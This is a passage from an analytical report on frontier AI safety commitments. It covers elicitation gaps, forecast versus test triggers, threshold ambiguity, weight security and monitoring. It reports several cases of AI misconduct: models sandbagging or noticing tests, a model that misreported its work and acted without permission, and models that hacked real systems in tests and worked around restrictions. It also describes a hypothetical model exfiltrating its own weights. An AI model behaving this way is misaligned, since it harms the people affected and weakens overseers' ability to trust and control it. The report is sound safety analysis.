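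Naptime helped less with another group of tasks, where the model had to crash a program. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of these had an easy solution that the test's designers had not intended. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt rose only from 26 percent with the original prompt to 32 percent with Naptime, and 20 attempts brought it to 55 percent. The unintended solution had therefore made the original test too easy, although the test was also too hard in another respect.

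Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that GPT-4 Turbo was a dangerous hacker. Their exercises always contained a security flaw, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look for one. But if a developer had set its warning level at 50 percent on the buffer-overflow tasks, the same model would have scored far below that level in Meta's test and well above it in Google's.

### More recent measurements

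Testers now routinely give models tools and room to reason, so they are less likely to repeat that mistake. A more common limit is the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes private hacking tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised the budget. The newest models, from November 2025, could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that testers usually allow.

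Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That increase could determine whether the model crosses a threshold.

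AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers longer attacks on two simulated networks, a corporate one and one that controls industrial equipment. Letting the models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, only the money for more tokens.

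In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also looked at other fields. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the larger one.

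| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
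| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reported a gain of about 25 percent on TerminalBench when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, though, models gained almost nothing from more than 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

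McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even if the model did not know which one. Models gained 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam when they were told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they were not. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see which attempt has worked, so this generous scoring suits tests of hacking. It suits tests of biology less well because a novice may need days and materials to test each suggestion.

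The choice of scaffold can also still affect a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That gap excludes runs interrupted by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

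The most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most on the harder tasks, contrary to Jason Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. But one scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

These experiments were cheap compared with training a model. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550. Skilled staff time is harder to find. Starace noted that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research, and less on the others. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, a little work on the scaffold improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had about ten days with the model and could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities.

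### Allowing for later improvements

A policy can require a developer to count abilities that a model does not yet show but that someone could easily bring out. Under its first policy, Anthropic counted a model as having reached the next safety level if it already had the specified abilities or could gain them through techniques costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. These techniques included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and better prompts. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what someone could achieve with just under $1 million.

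Refusal training made no difference under this rule, because removing it would almost certainly cost less than the rule allowed. But the rule covered only the best techniques known to Anthropic at the time, so it could not account for methods not yet invented. The allowance also depended on the model's cost, not on an attacker's resources. Karnofsky's imagined terrorist had $50,000, far less than the rule would usually cover, while a government that stole the weights could spend much more.

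METR (2024) recommended a safety margin to cover both the developer's own improvements before the next round of tests and the work of outsiders who might steal the weights. In its example protocol, METR suggested raising the measured score by an amount that depends on the developer's plans, adding more if the developer intends to publish the weights, because outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model. By METR's basic test, elicitation was inadequate if another team could quickly and predictably get a better score.

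METR also offered a very cautious limit. It thought a model that scored below one hour on METR's scale of task length was unlikely to pose a substantial risk, even after a further fourfold increase in effective compute. Frontier models no longer score that low, and GPT-5 was already above two hours on a similar scale in 2025.

Nobody knows how much elicitation is enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aimed for roughly the effort a motivated attacker would make, but acknowledged that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Putting in more effort than any likely attacker would be safer, but the company thought this was probably too cautious and a poor use of its researchers' time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google's policy at only 25 percent for explaining how it allows for later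 enhancements. It called for more detail on the enhancements testers use and on how the company ensures its buffer is wide enough.

Anthropic's early tests relied partly on the models being far from dangerous. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had helped to revise and implement the policy, wrote in 2024 that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models' capabilities, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation would have been unlikely to take them across. This argument is reasonable while the distance is clearly larger than any plausible elicitation gap. It gets weaker as models become more capable, and the developer has to estimate the distance using the same tests that understate what the models can do.

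### Models that recognise a test

A model may score low because it detects that it is being tested and acts differently, or because it does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers report what they find in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing.

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model commented on being in a test about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, and less to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Most of the clear cases came from scenarios that were extreme or that gave the test away, for example by telling the model that testers were checking for sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no sandbagging by a later model, Mythos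 5.1.

This is mildly reassuring, but monitoring can only catch sandbagging that leaves a trace. Testers can also fine-tune a model on examples of good performance, which may force it to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that this might work for known kinds of security flaw. It would not work for a kind that nobody has discovered, because there would be no examples to train on.

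### Forecasts fitted to low scores

A developer cannot avoid these problems by forecasting instead of testing, because capability forecasts usually start from the test scores of earlier models. If the tests missed an ability, the forecast will miss it too.

In the hacking example, two earlier models scored 20 and 35 percent, the central forecast for the next model was 71 percent, and the danger began at about 75 percent. Suppose someone invents a scaffold that raises scores as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would. With this scaffold, the earlier models would have scored 35 and 54 percent, and the central forecast would have been 84 percent. The forecast is now above the danger level, although the planned training run has not changed.

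The error is larger if newer models benefit more from the scaffold. If it does nothing for the older model but still raises the newer one from 35 to 54 percent, the trend becomes steeper and the forecast rises to 96 percent. McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with a fixed budget may understate newer models' abilities more, which suggests that this can happen. Similarly, Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

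Testing the finished model with the old scaffold would also give a score that was too low. But the developer could correct this by repeating the test with the new scaffold, often within weeks. Correcting the forecast would also require retesting the earlier models, some of which may no longer be available. By then the developer may also have trained the new model without the safeguards.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 under weak and strong elicitation. The two forecasts were 33 points apart, more than three times the usual error of their method. A developer with only the weakly elicited scores would have forecast a score 27 points too low.

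On Cybench, the hacking benchmark, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues suspected this was because people had put much less effort into getting good results on it. That may also be why even the higher forecast was too low, although faster progress in the models could explain it too.

AISI limits each attempt in its tests of hacking time horizons to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledged that this limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. The limit allows fair comparisons between models, but a developer that extends the trend in these horizons will predict what its next model can do with 2.5 million tokens, when an attacker might use 100 million.

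### Forecasting elicitation separately

A forecaster can reply that the gains from elicitation can be predicted too. The developer would forecast a model's score under ordinary test conditions, then add an estimate of how much better elicitation could improve it. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried this by expressing each improvement as a multiplier on training compute, but warned that their work involved a lot of guesswork. METR also wanted experiments to find out how scores rise with elicitation effort.

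This works best for token budgets. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a conversion rate close to the rule of thumb Ord discussed, in which ten times the inference compute has about the same effect as five times the training compute. If attackers in the hacking example use ten times as many tokens as the testers did, the forecast rises from 71 to 86 percent.

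Testers may be able to estimate this effect from short runs. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so a tester could measure the first few doublings and extrapolate. The gain differs between tasks, though. MIRI found that larger models gained more from each token on harder and longer tasks, so an estimate averaged across tasks may be too low for the ones that matter most. It also found that performance eventually plateaued, which AISI did not see in its longest attacks.

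The effect of a new method is harder to predict than the effect of more attempts. Before Naptime, a forecaster could have measured that GPT-4 Turbo scored 2 percent with one attempt, 12 percent with ten and 20 percent with twenty. Extending that curve to where Glazunov and Brand expected it to flatten would have given a forecast of about 50 percent. With Naptime's tools, the model scored 71 percent on its first attempt.

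A forecaster could use past inventions to guess how much the next one will help, but the estimate would be very uncertain. The forecast in the hacking example already ranged from 59 to 80 percent. If better elicitation could add anything from nothing to the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute, the range widens to 59 to 92 percent. The wider range better reflects the uncertainty but is harder to act on.

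The allowance could be smaller if the elicitation gap is shrinking. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* includes the argument that the gap has probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning already teaches models to use most of their easily accessible abilities. A forecaster could then look at how well a model does on the kinds of task it trained on and, to be cautious, assume that it could do equally well on messier tasks with better elicitation.

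This is a useful check, but the argument mainly concerns models that use about as many tokens as they did in training. Testers may now miss less of what a model can do at a given token budget, while someone who uses many more tokens can gain more than before. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 are some evidence against a general decline, although Starace ran the models with their reasoning modes off.

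### The "zone of ambiguity"

Sometimes the tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, got inconclusive results in biology and called this a "zone of ambiguity".

The zone starts at the score where testers can no longer rule out the dangerous capability and ends at the score where they can demonstrate it. Anthropic staff sometimes called the start a "yellow line" and the threshold itself a "red line". Weak elicitation moves the start to a lower score, because a model that does badly may be able to do more than the test showed. Unrealistic tests extend the zone upward, because even a perfect score on them does not demonstrate the dangerous capability.

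An if-then commitment therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the developer waits for proof of danger before adding safeguards, it may use a dangerous model without protection throughout the zone. If it adds them as soon as it can no longer prove safety, it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

Anthropic took the more cautious approach in May 2025, when it activated its stricter safeguards without proof that any model had crossed the threshold. The misuse safeguards mainly targeted people with fairly modest resources and expertise, and included classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic later reported that it had introduced the safeguards at a reasonable cost to its business.

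Nine months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic still could not tell whether they had been necessary. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 4, was too small to settle the question. Waiting for proof either way would have delayed the decision by more than nine months.

The ambiguity did more damage to Anthropic's hopes of persuading others. Anthropic had expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence with which to urge other companies and governments to act, but its case was weak because it was unsure whether its own models had reached one. METR's political argument for if-then commitments has the same problem, because it relies on people with different views accepting the same test result.

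If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, forecasters cannot check their predictions of when it would or learn from their mistakes. They can more easily predict when a model will enter the zone where tests cannot settle the question, for example by passing most of the quick tests, because everyone can see whether that has happened. A cautious developer needs its safeguards ready by then anyway.

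Anthropic could act on ambiguous evidence in 2025 because the safeguards existed and it had the means to adopt them. This may not be true at higher thresholds. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can yet protect a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. If a model may have reached a threshold that demands such protection, the developer will have to hold the model back or continue without the safeguard, and its tests may not show which choice is right.

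## The cost of finding a threshold after crossing it

Crossing a threshold leads to harm only if someone misuses or steals the model, or if the model itself does something dangerous. A developer that discovers the crossing late can still prevent some of these harms, but others may already have happened.

### Misuse through a product

If the danger is misuse by customers, a test after training is early enough, as long as it is accurate and the developer acts on it before release. OpenAI acted in time on a different kind of problem in September 2026, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to offer the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

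Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, judged it too unreliable to release.

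The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a finished model shortly before launch because of a test. It is not an example of finding a dangerous capability late, because the tests measured alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. A capability forecast would probably have missed the problem, since the model was more capable than its predecessors. Cancelling the launch protected only the people who would have used the product and could not undo anything that had gone wrong during training or testing.

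After release, a developer can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such withdrawal. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned on 1 July, although only some of the partners got Mythos 5 back.

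The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The concern was a weak safeguard, not a newly discovered capability. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These findings suggest the withdrawal was close to a false alarm, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

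The episode shows that a developer can remove a hosted model from all its users almost immediately. But users had already had access to the models for three days. If someone had obtained usable instructions for a weapon from Fable 5 in that time, they would still have the instructions after the model was withdrawn.

It also shows that a government can force a withdrawal without any published threshold. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the government's new arrangements as a de facto licensing system. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the controls on Anthropic. The government has kept its framework for such models secret. An if-then commitment is supposed to let a developer prepare for a known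 condition, which is difficult when the condition is secret.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a test is early enough only if the developer completes it before publication. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, people who had downloaded them could have kept using the model after 12 June.

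The test before publication therefore has to allow for everything that users might later do with the model. If someone invents a much better scaffold a year later, as Google's researchers did with Project Naptime, the developer of a hosted model can retest it and add safeguards, but a developer that has published the weights can only warn people. Developers can reduce this risk by hosting the model for some months before publishing the weights, so that users discover more of its abilities while the developer can still withdraw it.

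### Theft

A test after training comes too late to prevent theft during training, but it can still limit how long the weights remain poorly protected. Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of stealing them each month. If the developer secures the weights after one month, the total risk is 2 percent. If it takes a year, the risk is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent.

The strongest attackers may have a substantial chance of stealing a model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought determined states could steal the weights of frontier models, and that some suspected this had already happened. A thief may keep the weights secret, in which case fewer people can misuse them than if the developer had published them. But the developer cannot undo the theft and may never learn of it.

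OpenAI's response to the Astra results in August 2026 suggests what a developer can do quickly. OpenAI began adding encryption and other protection for the weights, isolated the model's test environments, and restricted its access to networks and tools, though these measures could not undo any earlier exposure. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because they did not yet meet the new standard.

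### Warnings shorter than the lead time

Improving the protection of model weights can take much longer than a few weeks. Many frontier safety policies draw on security levels defined by RAND. At level 3, a company can keep out hacking groups that do not work for a state. Level 5 would protect against the most capable state hackers, but RAND found that nobody can yet provide it.

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, gave the example of a model that can automate AI research to explain when a developer might need the higher security levels. Such a model might soon help to produce other dangerous capabilities, so the developer might need security strong enough to keep out states.

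In the earlier example, the safeguard had a lead time of eighteen months, but the developer learned that the threshold was near only six months before its model would reach it. The developer therefore had to pause for twelve months or break its commitment. A developer may be able to shorten the lead time by spending more money or moving staff, but some gap will often remain. Nobody knows the lead time for RAND's level 5, so the developer cannot know how early a warning it needs or how long a pause would last.

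With an evaluation trigger, a larger buffer can lengthen W. The table shows the buffer needed for different lead times at the two growth rates in effective compute implied by Gundlach and colleagues' work.

| Lead time | Buffer needed at 4.1x growth a year | Buffer needed at 6.7x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0x | 2.6x |
| 12 months | 4.1x | 6.7x |
| 18 months | 8.3x | 17x |
| 24 months | 17x | 45x |

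At these rates, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would last 11 to 15 months. That would be enough time to put many safeguards in place, but not one that takes a year and a half.

Within a single training run, the buffer runs out much sooner because compute grows faster. In the 100-day run described earlier, a sixfold buffer lasts from day 10 to day 60, so the developer has at most 50 days to build the safeguard. If that safeguard is strong weight security, the developer would almost certainly have to pause the run.

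The developer therefore has to start work on weight security well before such a run. A forecast made 18 months ahead would be very uncertain, but the developer can start without predicting the date, on the assumption that some future model will need the protection.

That is easier for a large company than for a small one. Painter described AI companies that had reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. Someone told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean stopping all other work and assigning the whole team of 30 to security. However early the warning came, a company of that size would have to pause its other work to build the safeguard. Painter therefore wanted security researchers to make strong protection much easier to adopt.

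#### Breaking or changing the commitment

A developer facing a long pause may look for reasons to continue. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because a competitor was doing so. METR's original proposal let a developer continue in this situation if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that stopping would make matters worse. The developer would have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real.

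A member of Painter's audience read the clause as permission for one developer to defect whenever another did. The clause does weaken the commitment when pausing would put a developer at the greatest disadvantage. Painter defended it by saying that developers would at least have to admit they were no longer managing the risk adequately. If several companies admitted this and named the limits they wished everyone would observe, governments might be able to impose those limits on all of them.

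A developer can also change its commitment before it faces the choice. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the safeguards for its higher safety levels might be impossible to implement without collective action. It considered defining them so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated the measures it planned to take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Its new plans included research into much stronger information security, which it presented as a public goal, not a binding commitment. Anthropic was open about the change and avoided a promise it might have had to break, but the change would not make the weights of a dangerous model any safer.

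### Harm from the model itself

A test after training comes too late to prevent harm that a model might cause on its own during training. Barnett and Thiergart gave the example of a model that gets past its developer's internal security and copies its weights to a server that nobody monitors. They concluded that tests can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that waiting for the tests may be dangerous.

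The tests can also cause harm. To measure hacking ability, testers tell a model to attack something, and they must contain the attack before they know how capable the model is. A model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so it might also be able to break out of a poorly secured test environment.

Several incidents of this general kind occurred in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests before release. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, seven weeks after releasing Mythos 5 to its partners.

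The connection was a human error, but that error does not fully explain what the models did. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, then gave it to Mythos 5 again. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

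In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes testing safer, but it may make it harder to learn how a model behaves on the open internet.

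These incidents show that testing carries risks and that a developer may not understand what happened until much later. They also show a limit of evaluation triggers, which is that a developer must decide how securely to run a test before seeing its result. The developer therefore needs either a forecast of the model's abilities or an environment built for the worst plausible case. The incidents do not show that any model pursued a hidden aim or had crossed a threshold without its developer's knowledge.

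Monitoring can limit the harm once training or testing has begun. In the Hugging Face incident, an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At the time, OpenAI monitored mainly the activities it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. It expanded its monitoring after the incident.

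Under the new system, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is much shorter than the weeks a round of capability tests can take. But a capable model could do a lot in that hour, and the system can respond only to behaviour it detects.

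### After the developer has paid for the run

A developer that finds a problem after training also has a stronger financial reason to ignore it. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the finished model will bring in $3 billion after operating costs. The developer gives up $2 billion in profit if it cancels before training, but the full $3 billion if it cancels afterwards, because the $1 billion is already spent. A company weighing that money against the risk would therefore need stronger reasons to stop after training than before.

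An advantage of waiting until after training is that the evidence is usually better. A forecast trigger calls for stopping earlier, when the developer would lose the least but the danger is hardest to prove. After training, the developer has test results, but also a nearly finished product and perhaps a launch date. If the results are ambiguous, as Anthropic's were in biology, the developer can easily choose the interpretation that allows the release.

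GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that developers do not always give in to these pressures. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. But OpenAI was in a good position to abandon the release, because it expected its future models to be even more capable and could move its efforts to them. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). OpenAI probably lost some sales and some of its lead over competitors because of the delay, but it did not have to leave the market.

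A developer would find it harder to shelve a model for a dangerous capability than for dishonesty. Better training may make the next model more honest, but if that model is also more capable, it will probably have the same dangerous capability and more. The developer would then have to hold back later models too, until the safeguards were ready. It might also be tempted to recover some of its investment by using the shelved model for its own research, which would leave the risks of theft and internal harm in place.

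Commitments can also improve incentives well before a training run begins. Painter had seen companies hire more people for security and safety after adopting frontier safety policies. Managers who had treated this work as separate from the main business realised that it could one day limit how fast they developed new models. A developer that has prepared is less likely to have to choose between a costly pause and breaking its commitment.

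### Reasons to tolerate some overshoot

Discovering late that a model has crossed a threshold may also do no harm. If the threshold in Karnofsky's weapons example is a 10 percent chance of success, a model that gives a novice an 11 percent chance is only slightly more dangerous than one that gives 9 percent. If the developer discovers the crossing a few weeks late, but before anyone outside the company has used the model, it can still add the safeguards or withhold the model.

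People may also adapt to a new capability before it does much damage. Karnofsky gave the example of a model that is very useful for fraud. After the first incidents, banks might invest in better detection, perhaps using similar AI, and prevent most of the possible losses. He therefore wanted developers to set thresholds only for threats that, despite such responses, would have a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

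These arguments justify tolerating small overshoots when the developer controls access to the model and can correct its mistake. They are weaker when the weights are stolen or published, because outsiders can keep improving a model the developer no longer controls. They also depend on the developer knowing that the overshoot is small, which is hard to establish if the tests understate the model's abilities.

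Stopping too early also has drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, whether or not those models turn out to be dangerous. Karnofsky argued that, in principle, the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their drawbacks, including delays to beneficial uses.

The June withdrawal cut customers off from both models for almost three weeks. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that American developers had learned the government could suspend their main products with little notice. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

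The security benefit may have been small. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests support this for the reported technique, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do the same things. The withdrawal may even have weakened security, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair software flaws also lost access to it. The government did not approve its return to any of them until 26 June.

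## A worked comparison of the two triggers' errors

A developer can avoid overshooting a threshold by stopping well below it, but a wider margin holds back more harmless models. Both triggers need a margin, and the better trigger gives the same protection with a smaller one. This simple comparison assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute and that the threshold lies at a known level of compute. Neither assumption is quite true, so the numbers are illustrative.

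The calculation uses base-10 logarithms so that growth factors can be added instead of multiplied. A tenfold increase in effective compute counts as 1, a fourfold increase as 0.60 and a doubling as 0.30.

### The buffer for an evaluation trigger

D is the evaluation interval, L is the growth in effective compute during the evaluation lag, and e is the elicitation gap. If weak elicitation makes a model look like one with half its effective compute, e is 0.30.

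In the worst case, a model falls just short of setting off the trigger at one round of tests. It grows by D before the next round, which does set off the trigger, and by L more before the developer acts. It was also more capable than the tests showed throughout, by e. To stop it below the threshold, the developer needs a buffer of at least

B = D + L + e

Suppose the developer tests after every fourfold increase, so D is 0.60. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the developer takes six months to run the tests and decide, L is 0.50. Six months is very long for a software test but shorter than the biology trial. The buffer must then be 1.10 plus e. Even with perfect elicitation, the developer has to act while the model is a factor of about 12.6 below the threshold.

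The first frontier safety policies had smaller buffers. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was 0.78 on this scale, and its fourfold interval used up 0.60. The remaining 0.18 had to cover both the lag and the elicitation gap. At tenfold yearly growth, it would cover about two months of lag if elicitation were perfect. With a six-month lag, a model could reach 2.1 times the threshold before anyone acted. Google set its minimum buffer equal to its sixfold interval, which left nothing for lag or elicitation.

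### The margin for a forecast trigger

A forecast trigger has no interval and no lag, because the developer decides before training starts. It needs a margin because forecasts have errors. The forecast's standard error, s, is also measured in effective compute. If s is 0.30, the finished model will often be about as capable as the developer expected from a run half or twice the size.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can choose its level of protection by keeping the forecast z standard errors below the threshold. With z at 1.645, a run right at the limit has a 5 percent chance of crossing. The developer must also add e, because a forecast based on under-elicited scores will be too low by the same amount as the scores. The margin is therefore

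M = z × s + e

### The break-even error

The elicitation gap appears in both formulas, so it cancels. The forecast trigger needs the smaller margin only if z × s is less than D + L. In the example, D + L is 1.10 and z is 1.645, so s must be below 1.10 / 1.645 = 0.67, a factor of about 4.7.

The gap cancels only if it is the same size in both cases. The sizes differ when a new scaffold helps newer models more than older ones. If the forecast's gap is larger by 0.20, the break-even error falls from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 3.5.

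Real forecasts may be accurate enough to beat this. The best compute-based method that Pimpale and colleagues tried had an error of 10.5 percentage points. In the hacking example, an error of that size near the predicted score is equivalent to an s of about 0.4, or a factor of 2.5. Without e, the forecast trigger would need a margin of 0.66 and the evaluation trigger a buffer of 1.10. At tenfold yearly growth, the forecast trigger would stop the developer about 8 months before it reached the threshold, and the evaluation trigger would stop it about 13 months before. But Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores over short periods, and a forecast of a dangerous ability would probably be less accurate.

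The buffer for tests covers the worst case, while the forecast allows a 5 percent chance of a miss, but the comparison changes little if tests are allowed the same 5 percent. If the model is equally likely to enter the buffer at any point between two rounds, the developer can reduce D by 5 percent. The buffer then falls from 1.10 to 1.07 and the break-even error from 4.7 to 4.5.

### Changing the inputs

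The tenfold growth rate comes from *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom are at Google DeepMind. They multiplied yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for hardware spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they rounded down to 10 to be conservative. This rate describes the total supply of effective compute, and the largest training runs may grow at a different rate.

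Raw compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure and estimates that algorithms improve twofold to sixfold a year, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 to 30 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of sixfold a year for algorithms, but its estimates range from 1 to 50 times depending on which family of models the researchers used. Combined with Epoch's figure for raw compute, that range would mean effective compute grows by a factor of 5 to 250 a year.

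A single growth rate is also a simplification. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that algorithmic progress over a decade could be as little as 20-fold for very small training runs, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implies 22,000-fold.

The table changes one or two inputs at a time. The last column gives the largest forecast error at which the forecast trigger still needs the smaller margin, assuming a 5 percent chance of a miss.

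| Change to the example | D + L | Break-even forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 4.7x |
| Twofold interval | 0.80 | 3.1x |
| Sixfold interval | 1.28 | 6.0x |
| Growth of 5x a year | 0.95 | 3.8x |
| Growth of 30x a year | 1.34 | 6.5x |
| Growth of 250x a year | 1.80 | 12x |
| Lag of two weeks | 0.64 | 2.5x |
| Lag of eight months | 1.27 | 5.9x |
| Training paused during tests | 0.60 | 2.3x |
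| Twofold interval, training paused during tests | 0.30 | 1.5x |

Faster growth favours forecasts, because the model gains more during each lag. In practice, faster growth would probably also make forecasts less accurate, but the table does not include this effect.

If real forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.5, they need a smaller margin than tests in most of these cases. They need about the same margin as tests that take two weeks, and a larger one than tests during which the developer pauses training. Pausing sets L to zero, so the buffer has to cover only D and e, but pausing is practical only for short tests, such as those for hacking. Tests may therefore be the better trigger for hacking, and forecasts for biology.

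### What the calculation leaves out

The buffer is sized for a model that grows by no more than D between tests. If the developer adopts a method worth a sudden tenfold increase and does not notice the gain until the next round, the model has grown by at least 1.0 instead of 0.60, and the buffer has to be at least 1.50 plus e.

Barnett and Thiergart warned that a dangerous capability could arrive together with its precursor. No buffer would help in that case, and a forecast based on scores for the same precursor would have the same weakness.

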